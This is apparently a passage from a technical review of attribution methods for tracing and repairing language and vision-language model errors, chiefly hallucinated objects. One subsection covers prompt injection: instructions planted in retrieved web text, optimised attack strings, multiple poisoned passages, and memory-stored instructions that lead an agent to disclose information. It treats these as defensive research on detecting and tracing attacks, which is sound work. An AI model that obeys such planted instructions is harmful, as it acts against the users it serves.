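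A patch can move the output merely by disturbing the model. In *What Would Falsify It?*, for example, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models often followed the expert but rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answer. To test whether the explanation still drew on the added sentence, Eftekharizadeh copied internal states from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B (2025) answered into the run in which it explained. This moved the measured output by 0.194. Copying states from a prompt in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the movement depended on which option the expert had named.

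Part of the problem was that removing the sentence for comparison had shortened the prompt, so the copied states were inserted at the wrong words. When a neutral sentence of the same length replaced it, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. With only 40 questions, this result does not rule out a small real effect. Experiments that patch a date should still include a patch from a prompt with a third date, to check whether the answer changes to match that date or is merely disrupted.

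### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes one run per component for each example. Attribution patching replaces these with a gradient. Writing $\delta_c = a_c' - a_c$ for the change that the patch would make, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \nabla_{a_c} M \cdot \delta_c$$

Computing every $\delta_c$ takes two forward passes and computing every gradient takes one backward pass, which is enough to give an estimate for all 1,024 of LLaVA's heads. The method is analogous to gradient times input, but for internal states, and it can fail in the same way when the patch is large.

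Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. The true effect minus the estimate is

$$\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_c^{\top} H \delta_c + \Phi(\delta_c)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the component's state, and $\Phi$ is whatever remains. The first term measures how much the slope changes along the direction of the patch. A developer can compute it with one additional backward pass, without ever writing out the full matrix, and add it to the estimate.

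If $M(a) = a^3$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2, the true effect is $8 - 1 = 7$. The slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3, and the correction raises this to 6. Splitting the patch into two half-steps and correcting each gives 2.25 and 4.5, or 6.75 in total, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. In general, the bound on this error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, while the computation grows only linearly.

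Earlier attempts to repair attribution patching focused on the local curvature, meaning the curvature of the component itself, such as a single neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting for local curvature alone gave an error above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

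They compared the estimates with real activation patching on open models from 2019 to 2024. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the years task, it completes a span of years with a later year.

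| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019), names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M (2023), names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The one-step correction made the estimates for Pythia-410M on the names task much worse, because the patches were too large for a single step. The results for factual recall are more worrying for anyone tracing a false statement. Across five models, attribution patching had errors of 42% to 69% on this task, and five correction steps reduced them only to between 32% and 64%. Integrated gradients along the same path, using ten steps, did no better on the models small enough to run it. With enough steps it should match the true effect, so either ten were too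 few or the error has some other source.

These errors can change which heads a developer selects. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A developer who shortlisted the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

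Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta_c^{\top} H \delta_c|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}_c|}$$

The head that detects repeated words scored 1.32, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, flagging components above this level caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components on GPT-2 gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. The 28% figure seems optimistic, because computing the score already requires the same second derivative as the one-step correction. Flagging makes more sense for choosing which components get the five-step correction or a real patch.

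### From scores to a set of sites

The heads that caused the model to invent an oven may not be the ones that cause it to invent the next object. Developers therefore average each component's scores over many examples of the same error and rank the components by the average. Noisier scores require more examples. Yang and colleagues judged 500 captions to be enough because the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from 1,000.

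Researchers then have to choose how many components to keep, since there is no natural cut-off. Yang and colleagues intervened on the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 10 in MiniGPT-4 (2023), after checking how intervening on more heads affected hallucination and text quality. They also counted the heads that scored above a quarter of the highest score, and found 42 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, 37 in the 13-billion one and 10 in the 34-billion one. The larger models may concentrate the error in fewer heads, but one exceptionally high score would also raise the threshold and shorten the list.

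When there are too many components to ablate individually, a developer can use attribution patching to make a shortlist, then ablate or patch each component on it. The shortlist should be several times longer than the final set because attribution patching can rank an important component too low, as it did with the head in GPT-2 that fell to 27th place. Ablating the final set together also helps, because two heads may overlap, which makes their joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects, or back each other up, which makes it larger.

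The choice of heads has to be tested on different examples from those used to make it. Even if none of LLaVA's 1,024 heads had any effect and the scores were pure noise, the highest score would lie about three standard deviations above the average. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three groups, one for developing the method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final test. On the second group, erasing a direction associated with the expert's choice in Llama-3.2-1B (2024) had an estimated effect of 0.0018, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. But in the final test the estimate was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

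### When contribution and effect disagree

The cheapest way to score components uses no intervention at all. Direct attribution splits the output into the share that each component added. It is simplest in a reward model, which gives an answer a single number for quality and helps to train chat models. Leaving out normalisation, with $w$ for the weights that turn the final vector into the reward, the reward is

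$$r = w^{\top} h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l}\left(w^{\top}\mathrm{attn}_l + w^{\top}\mathrm{mlp}_l\right) + b$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the vector that enters the first layer, $\mathrm{attn}_l$ and $\mathrm{mlp}_l$ are what layer $l$ adds, and $b$ is a constant.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these contributions with the effects of activation patching in two open reward models from 2024, each with 32 attention and 32 MLP blocks. The patches swapped a block's states between a preferred answer and a rejected one. If contributions predicted patching effects, the rank correlations between them would be close to 1.

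| Type of answer pair | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks contributed most to Skywork's reward, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units. Patching, however, had its largest effect, 30.31 units, at the first MLP block. A developer who chose where to intervene based on the contributions would have changed the last blocks, where patching had almost no effect.

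The result may not generalize, because each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Swapping the first block's states over a whole answer is also close to swapping the words themselves, so a large effect is weak evidence of where the model scores helpfulness. An effect of 30 units is nearly five times the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness (6.4), which suggests that the patched states resembled neither answer. Direct attribution is a poor guide here, but the patching ranking is not clearly a good one either. The comparison also doesn't test attribution patching, which, unlike direct attribution, takes later layers into account.

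Nadaf suggests that parallel paths make up for a late block when it is patched, but has not tested this. This kind of compensation, in which other components change their output when one is switched off, is called self-repair. In GPT-2, certain heads take over a task only after a researcher switches off the heads that normally do it. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the logit of "oven" and head B adds 0.2. With A switched off, B adds 1.0, so the logit falls by only 0.2 and A looks unimportant. Two passages with the same wrong date cause a similar problem for input attribution, but both passages are present from the start, whereas most of B's contribution appears only after A is switched off.

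Holding every later component at its original output while switching off A removes the compensation, and the logit then falls by the full 1.0. This is the right measure for explaining how the model produced "oven". The fall of 0.2 is more relevant for choosing where to intervene, because B will compensate in the repaired model too. The developer would have to intervene on both heads, and finding such pairs by testing every combination takes a lot of compute, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. COAR, a 2024 method, instead switches off random groups of components and fits a linear model to the results.

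### When the score covers too much text

Even a good method can miss a known pathway if it measures the wrong part of the output. In early work with a different kind of hint, Eftekharizadeh found that 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B accounted for 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kinds from the same layers. When the score covered the full sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the whole effect.

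Most words in a sequence have little to do with the hint, so a score computed over all of them is high for components that matter for writing text in general. The contrastive influence score avoids much of this problem because it is computed only on object words. In the oven example, one would measure only the logit of "oven" at the point where the model writes it.

Eftekharizadeh then applied the test to the explanations, this time with the sentence about the expert. On one set of questions, the top components did 2.42 times as well as random ones. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the effect was also too small relative to its variation. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the test had not localised the expert's influence on the explanation. The result does not show whether such an influence exists, because a weak signal can look the same as one spread over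 many components.

### A standard for accepting a localisation

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) set out in advance what a set of attention heads must do to count as a localisation. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that plans and runs interpretability experiments. In one study, it looked for heads that help a model distinguish facts from people's beliefs. The model might be told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked either where it really is or where James thinks it is.

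Mechanist ranked heads by how sensitive the correct answer's log probability was to their weights, and left out heads that mattered strongly for plain factual questions. It then switched off the top candidates and accepted them only if all of these conditions held:

- Accuracy on the target question fell by at least 0.30.
- The fall exceeded the average for 20 random sets of the same number of heads by at least two standard deviations.
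- Accuracy on the other belief question and on plain factual questions fell by no more than 0.10.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by no more than 5%.

Mechanist also compared each candidate set with 20 random selections of the same number of individual weights. A set that failed any condition counted as only partly localised or not localised.

In Pythia-1B (2023), switching off a single head lowered accuracy on questions about what James thinks from 0.86 to 0.34, while perplexity rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on what James thinks to 1.00. Since the model had only two answers to choose from, it gave James's belief in 79% of the questions about reality. These three heads therefore seem to stop the model from repeating whatever belief it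 has just read. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the same function involved 25 heads, so an error may not always trace to just a few heads.

The rule is strict because it requires both a large effect and limited damage. However, Wang and colleagues ranked and checked the heads on the same 227 propositions, keeping separate propositions only for the later interventions. Random heads are also a fairly weak baseline, because most heads do little for any particular task. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the candidates, as Eftekharizadeh did, would make the comparison stricter.

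The rule would also need adapting to trace an error, since Mechanist looked for heads that support correct answers. In the oven example, switching off the chosen heads would have to lower the share of invented objects by an amount fixed beforehand, and by clearly more than switching off random heads from the same layers. The test would have to use photographs that weren't used to choose the heads, and the model would have to mention as many of the real objects as before.

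## Mitigation at the input and the next token

The simplest repairs don't change the model's heads or weights. A developer can delete part of the input and have the model answer again, or check each proposed token before adding it to the output. In both cases, the attribution score determines the change, so the developer doesn't have to search for a separate place to intervene.

### Pruning the context

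Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute an answer to the sentences of its context by deleting many of them at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. In their tests, 32 subsets were enough.
2. Run the model on each subset $v$, find the probability $p(v)$ of the original answer and convert it to log odds, $g(v) = \log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}$, which a linear model can predict more easily because they have no upper or lower limit.
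3. Fit a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from the sentences kept. Each sentence's weight in this model is its attribution score.

With $n$ subsets, and $v_{ij}$ equal to 1 if subset $i$ keeps sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i) - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would take 99.

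Random deletion also handles duplicates better. In the earlier example, passages A and B state the same wrong fact. The log odds of the wrong answer are 1.51 with both passages, 1.05 with either one and −2.95 with neither, so adding A raises the log odds by 0.46 when B is present and by 4.00 when B is absent. Both cases are equally common in random subsets, so A and B each get a weight of about 2.2 (ignoring the penalty). The method works less well with five copies, because a copy matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one subset out of 16. All five would be missing in about one of the 32 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail in such cases, and suggest checking its predictions on a few deletions that it wasn't fitted to.

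To improve an answer, the developer keeps only the highest-scoring sentences and asks the question again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using 256 runs per answer to compute the scores. HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents among several irrelevant ones, and Natural Questions pairs search queries with Wikipedia articles. Pruning raised the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, on both datasets.

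Pruning can correct a wrong answer even though it keeps the sentences the model used to produce it. The researchers distinguish between a model that relies on the wrong sentences and one that finds the right sentences but misreads them because the rest of the context distracts it. Pruning can only help with the second failure. If the model overlooked one of the two documents it needed, pruning may delete that document and make the error harder to correct. The experiment compared pruned contexts only with full ones, so it doesn't show whether simply keeping the sentences most similar to the question would have worked as well.

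The cost is high for a system that answers many questions, since even 32 runs make attributing an answer about 32 times as expensive as generating it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced most of these runs with attention weights. Averaging attention over all heads is unreliable, so their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. With $\theta_h$ for the learned trust in head $h$ and $A_h(s)$ for the attention that the head gives to source $s$ while the model writes the answer, the score is

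$$a_s = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

Learning the $\theta_h$ took 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 training examples. That is 64,000 runs, the same computation as using ContextCite on 2,000 answers. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of a single run. AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as fitting a new linear model for each answer, including on Phi-3.5-mini (2024), where average attention did poorly. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, pruning with AT2 also improved answers more than pruning with average attention or with 32 deletions per answer.

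### Finding a planted passage

When an attacker has planted text in the context, the developer needs to remove the highest-scoring passage. In a prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction, such as one in a web page to ignore the user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether ContextCite ranked such text first, using two models from 2024.

| Model | Planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
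|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instruction | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Optimised string of characters | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction inside optimised text | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The paper's main text claims a rate above 95%, which is true only of the Llama-3-8B attacks. The two optimised sets also contain only attacks that had worked, and the researchers made 1,000 attempts to get the 22 optimised strings. These figures don't measure false alarms. Even a harmless context has a highest-scoring sentence, so someone still has to read the flagged text, as the researchers intended. In one case, ContextCite attributed a refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the planted string.

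An attacker may also plant several passages that support the same answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows why plain attention scores fail in this case. A head's attention weights sum to one, so if ten tokens score equally, none can receive more than a tenth. AttnTrace scores random subsets of the passages, which are likely to contain fewer of the planted ones, and averages the results. Within each passage, it counts only the few tokens with the most attention. On HotpotQA, with five planted passages per question, 95% of the passages it selected (five per question) were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, an earlier method based on deletion. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. The default model in these tests was Llama-3.1-8B (2024).

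AttnTrace starts from an output already identified as malicious, so it helps investigate an attack but doesn't detect one by itself. When the model that wrote the answer is closed, Wang and colleagues assume that the investigator can run the attribution on an open model instead. The scores then describe what would have influenced the open model, which may differ from what influenced the closed one.

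Detection is more urgent for agents because they act through tools, for example by sending an email. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's request accounts for each tool call or whether the call depends on untrusted content beyond what the request warrants. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out to decide when to clean untrusted content, which saves computation because the cleaning runs only on suspicious text. In its tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), cleaning removed the planted text's influence, and the user's request again had the most influence. However, suspicious text isn't always the cause of an agent's action. In one case from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), an instruction stored in the agent's memory led it to disclose information much later, so cleaning the latest tool output would not have prevented the disclosure. In another, the agent ignored an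 injected instruction and completed the user's task.

### Removing part of an image

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, apply deletion to photographs. Their method, EAGLE, divides an image into regions, 64 in the main setting, and looks for a small set $S$ that both supports the chosen words on its own and weakens them when it is missing. With $V$ for all the regions and $y_i$ for the words to explain, it maximises

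$$F(S) = \sum_i p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \big[1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S)\big]$$

The first sum is the "insight score" and the second is the "necessity score". Suppose the model gives "oven" a probability of 0.6 when it sees only the cabinet, and 0.1 when the cabinet is hidden. The cabinet then scores 0.6 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.5. Testing every combination of regions is impossible, so EAGLE adds one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises $F$ the most. Ranking all 64 regions this way takes 2,080 evaluations.

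The ranking also helps show whether the image is worth changing. EAGLE reveals the regions in ranked order, subtracts a word's lowest probability from its probability at each step, and adds up the differences. If "oven" has a probability of 0.6 at every step, the total is zero and the word comes from the model's learned associations with kitchens. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.7, the total is 0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the word depends on the image. Removing a region makes sense only in the second case.

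Chen and colleagues tested removal on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For questions the model had answered wrongly, they used EAGLE to find the responsible regions and removed these one by one until the answer became correct. They measured the average share of regions they had to remove, and the share of errors they could correct by removing at most 10% of the regions (six out of 64). The table shows EAGLE's improvement over the best competing attribution method.

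| Model | Reduction in regions removed | Increase in errors corrected within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 82.3% | 106.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 73.1% | 109.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B (2025) | 83.4% | 106.4% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of more than 100% means that the number of corrected errors more than doubled. The best competitor must therefore have corrected fewer than half of the errors within the limit. The competitors were other attribution methods. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how much of the correction comes from hiding part of the image, regardless of which part.

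A deployed system could not use this procedure as it stands, because it requires the correct answer in advance. If the model wrongly answers "yes", EAGLE computes the attribution for "no", and the removal stops when the model answers "no". Anyone who already knows the correct answer could correct the output directly. Chen and colleagues present the experiment as a way to explain hallucinations and say that mitigation is not its main aim.

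The explanations could still help a developer who has a set of labelled errors. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in one photograph because of a surfboard, so the developer might add training pictures that contrast the two. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, and recognised it once the fork's head was removed. But the altered photograph would be a poor input for questions about the fork. The search is also slow. It took 258 seconds per example on LLaVA-1.5 captions, compared with 15 for a gradient method, though it needed less than half the memory.

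### Rejecting the next token

Attribution can also act before an error reaches the output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, measure how strongly each new token depends on the words the model has already written. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with $A$ for the matrix of attention weights and $\nabla A$ for the gradient of the model's loss with respect to those weights, the saliency is

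$$S^{l,h} = \big|A^{l,h} \odot \nabla A^{l,h}\big|$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A connection scores highly if it has a large weight and a small change in that weight would affect the prediction. The method combines the heads in each layer, normalises the result and averages the current token's scores over earlier output tokens and selected layers. It is close to gradient times input, with attention weights in place of token vectors.

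In about 12,000 tokens from three models, hallucinated tokens had much lower saliency towards the preceding word than correct ones. Average saliency was 0.193 for hallucinated tokens and 0.472 for correct ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.355 and 0.664 in Qwen2-VL-7B (2024). Between 68% and 76% of the tokens in the lowest tenth of the saliency scale were hallucinated, but so were 18% to 28% of those in the highest tenth. A cut-off will therefore miss some errors and reject some correct words.

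The first intervention, saliency-guided rejection sampling, draws a candidate from the most probable next tokens and accepts it only if

$$S(c) \geq \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} S(x_j)$$

where $H$ contains the recent output tokens and $\alpha$ is usually 0.6. If the recent tokens average 0.5, the threshold is 0.3, so the method would reject "oven" at 0.2 and might accept "sink" at 0.35. If every candidate it tries fails, it takes the one with the highest saliency.

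The second, local coherence reinforcement (LocoRE), strengthens the next token's attention to recent output by multiplying the attention weights on that output by $1+\beta$. With $\beta = 0.15$, a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.115. The table shows the percentages for invented objects in captions.

| Intervention | LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs | LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRi | Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIRs | Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIRi |
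|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 13.9 | 25.0 | 7.3 |
| LocoRE only | 38.4 | 10.2 | 23.5 | 6.8 |
| Rejection only | 36.5 | 9.0 | 20.5 | 5.6 |
| Both | 35.6 | 8.2 | 19.3 | 5.1 |

Rejection gives most of the improvement, and LocoRE adds little to it. With rejection on, increasing LocoRE's strength $\beta$ to 1.0 raised LLaVA's CHAIRs to 50.2, which is worse than with no intervention. The paper recommends $\beta = 1.2$ at one point, which must be a mistake.

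The captions do not seem to have improved merely by including less. In a separate comparison, LLaVA mentioned 75.4% of the real objects with both interventions and 75.2% with ordinary beam search, and its captions were only slightly shorter (98.2 against 102.2). These figures warrant some caution because the paper reports the same recall and length for LocoRE alone, although rejection should have changed the captions. The gains also vary by model. On InternVL-13B (2023), CHAIRs fell only from 45.4 to 45.2 and CHAIRi worsened from 12.7 to 14.0, although the paper's table marks both as improvements.

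Computing a gradient for every candidate adds 30% to 40% to the time per token. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs further, to 30.0, but increased the time from 30.8 to 41.2 milliseconds per token and risked making the text less fluent. Rejection also needs so much memory that Zhang and colleagues could not run it on models with 72 billion parameters. LocoRE needs no gradient and adds less than 2% to the time per token, so it may be more practical for a large model. However, on Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) it lowered CHAIRs only from 43.6 to 41.8.

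It is less certain whether low saliency causes hallucination. When the researchers weakened the saliency of correct tokens in LLaVA by 80%, CHAIRs rose from 35.6 to 56.0, which supports a causal link. But weakening other connections by the same amount might also have increased errors, and they report no such control. They also don't test a version that rejects the same number of candidates at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from the saliency score.

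The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the ablation results of Yang and colleagues, who found that the heads responsible for LLaVA's hallucinated objects attend far more to text than to the image. LocoRE strengthens attention to text in every head, yet hallucination falls. Both findings could be true, because attention to text may help in some heads and do harm in others. Still, saliency towards earlier words measures whether a token fits the caption, not whether the photograph supports it. For example, "oven" fits a caption about a kitchen even if the photograph shows no oven. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some hallucinated tokens have high saliency, and the rejection rule would not reject them.

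### When the fault is in the model

Deleting an input is a lasting fix if the input itself is the problem. Once a developer has traced a bad answer to a planted document, removing that document from the database protects everyone who would have retrieved it, but it does not make the model less likely to follow the next planted instruction.

Deleting accurate input can do harm. In the earlier example of a model that confuses two editions of a book, one passage may give both dates. Deleting that passage removes the wrong date, but also the only evidence for the right one.

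Pruning and region removal also have to be repeated for every input. Rejection and LocoRE run on all inputs automatically, but only while the developer keeps them on. The heads and weights that led LLaVA to write "oven" are unchanged, so the next photograph of a kitchen may lead to the same mistake.

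## Mitigation at attention heads and activations

To stop LLaVA from mentioning objects that aren't in the image, such as an oven, a developer has to change the components that lead it to do so. Yang and colleagues used ablation to find such components in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small set of attention heads that give text 4.75 times as much attention as the image. They then intervened on these heads, first while the model was generating text and later by retraining them.

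### Less attention to text, or more to the image

If these heads rely too much on text, a developer can shrink their attention weights on text or enlarge their weights on the image. Yang and colleagues tried both on 500 COCO photographs. Shrinking text attention lowered CHAIRi, but enlarging image attention by up to 3.5 times did not. Shrinking text attention in randomly chosen heads didn't produce the same improvement, so the effect depended on the choice of heads. Setting text attention to zero lowered the captions' BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written text.

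Yang and colleagues suggest that the vectors at text tokens contain directions that image tokens cannot reproduce, so extra image attention leaves some of the text's influence in place. Their evidence is weak, because their formula measures how large one set of vectors is when projected onto the other, not how much the projection leaves out. Their test may also not have increased image attention enough. Text attention starts at 4.75 times image attention, so multiplying the image weights by 3.5 still leaves it about 1.36 times as large. Multiplying the text weights by 0.2 would make the two roughly equal.

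Increasing attention to the image may help if it targets the relevant parts. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens attention to salient parts of the image, weakens attention to system prompts and nearby text, and reports less hallucination. Because the method combines these changes, the result doesn't show that strengthening attention to the image would work alone.

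The hallucination heads probably got their behavior from Vicuna-7B, the text-only model LLaVA was built from. The top hallucination head's attention pattern over the words of a caption had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the same head's pattern in Vicuna, compared with 0.63 for the lowest-ranked head. When Yang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's training on images, the attention of the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than that of the comparison heads, which suggested that further training should concentrate on the hallucination heads.

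### Switching off text attention and retraining the heads

The first repair, adaptive deactivation, acts while the model writes. At each new token, it adds up the attention that each of the top 20 heads gives to text. If the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, set to 0.4 for LLaVA, it removes the head's text attention for that token:

$$A_h(j) \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for every text token } j, \quad \text{if } \sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_h(j) > \tau$$

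A head with 0.7 of its attention on text would lose all of that text attention, and its output would then come mainly from the image. A head with 0.3 on text would not change. The method takes about as long as ordinary decoding, but it needs the attention weights, which memory-saving implementations such as FlashAttention don't store.

The second repair retrains 30 heads, along with the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. For each training caption $y$ with image $v$ and prompt $x$, it minimises

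$$\sum_{t}\Big[-\log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{h} \log A_h^{\text{text}}\Big]$$

where $A_h^{\text{text}}$ is head $h$'s total attention to text and $\lambda$ is 2. The first term rewards predicting the caption correctly, and the second rewards looking away from text. Because of the logarithm, halving a head's text attention earns the same reward whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.08 to 0.04. The second term would therefore push text attention towards zero, and only the first term keeps the head reading the words it needs. Training took 200 steps, less than 3% of the computation used for LLaVA's original instruction tuning.

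The table gives the percentages on 500 COCO photographs.

| Intervention | LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs | LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRi | MiniGPT-4, CHAIRs | MiniGPT-4, CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 13.3 | 40.6 | 13.7 |
| Adaptive deactivation | 29.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Retraining the heads | 35.0 | 8.7 | 32.0 | 11.4 |

Another table in the paper gives 8.8 instead of 8.0 for deactivation on LLaVA, which makes little difference. How the heads are ranked matters more. When Yang and colleagues picked heads by their effect on hallucinated words alone, without the contrastive correction, deactivation lowered CHAIRs only to 41.8.

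Both repairs also worked on Nocaps, which includes objects that COCO doesn't. LLaVA's CHAIRs fell from 43.2 to 35.6 with deactivation and to 35.4 with retraining. The reduction from deactivation was about a third of the reduction on COCO, but it shows that the heads also affect objects that weren't used to find them. Larger models from 2024 improved less. Deactivation lowered CHAIRs from 28.4 to 22.6 on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 23.2 to 20.4 on LLaVA-v1.6-34B. On Chameleon-30B, it lowered CHAIRs from 38.0 to 34.8 but left CHAIRi almost unchanged.

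Retraining 30 random heads in LLaVA gave a CHAIRs of 54.4, slightly worse than the original model, so the training recipe alone doesn't explain the gain. Retraining every parameter gave 56.3, but that comparison is harder to interpret because a recipe that works well for 30 heads may not work well for seven billion parameters.

Three people rated 500 captions from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for avoiding hallucination rose from 3.25 to 3.87 with deactivation and to 3.78 with retraining. The score for quality fell from 3.99 to 3.85 with deactivation but was 4.01 with retraining. A caption can be good and still leave things out, so these ratings can't replace a count of the real objects that the captions still mention.

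### An adapter for 32 heads

Sandhu and colleagues did count them, in a later study of the same model. They also selected heads differently:

1. They had LLaVA describe 200 COCO photographs and marked each object word as correct or hallucinated.
2. They ranked all 1,024 heads by how much less attention each gave to the image around hallucinated words than around correct ones.
3. They ablated the strongest candidates one at a time, along with some heads from outside the shortlist, and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words.
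4. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, which were spread over 19 layers.

Testing heads from outside the shortlist was a sensible precaution, since attention weights can mislead. But the ablation step measured only hallucinated words, so LLaVA may need some of the 32 heads for naming objects in general. The contrastive score addresses this problem.

Sandhu and colleagues then trained the heads with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

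$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, with $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$. A 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix in LLaVA has about 16.8 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536. The adapter changed the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, and a mask restricted learning to the parts of these matrices that belong to the 32 heads.

Each training example paired a human-written caption with a LLaVA caption that contained hallucinations. Training raised the probability of the human caption relative to the LLaVA caption. The human captions were also much shorter, so the adapter could learn to be brief as well as accurate.

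### The grounding penalty

The second part of the repair works during writing and uses the same 32 heads. It first computes the average share of their attention that goes to the image. With $H$ for the set of heads and $\alpha_{h,i}$ for the attention that head $h$ gives to position $i$, the grounding score at step $t$ is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} \alpha_{h,i}}{\sum_j \alpha_{h,j}}$$

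If the score falls below a threshold $\theta$, the method lowers the logit $\ell_v$ of every word $v$ on a list of object names:

$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v + \lambda \min(0,\, g_t - \theta)$$

Sandhu and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.08 and $\lambda$ to 10. If 5% of the heads' attention goes to the image, each object word's logit drops by 0.3, which multiplies its odds against a non-object word by about 0.74. Even if none of the attention goes to the image, the logit drops by only 0.8, which multiplies the odds by about 0.45.

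The penalty is the same for every object word, so it can't make the model rank "refrigerator" above "oven". It can only tip a close choice towards a word that isn't an object. In the kitchen example, the penalty alone left the oven in the caption, and combining the penalty with the adapter removed it cleanly.

The main test used 400 other COCO photographs.

| Intervention | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average words |
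|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.156 | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 0.265 | 0.104 | 27.6 |
| Penalty only | 0.310 | 0.141 | 62.1 |
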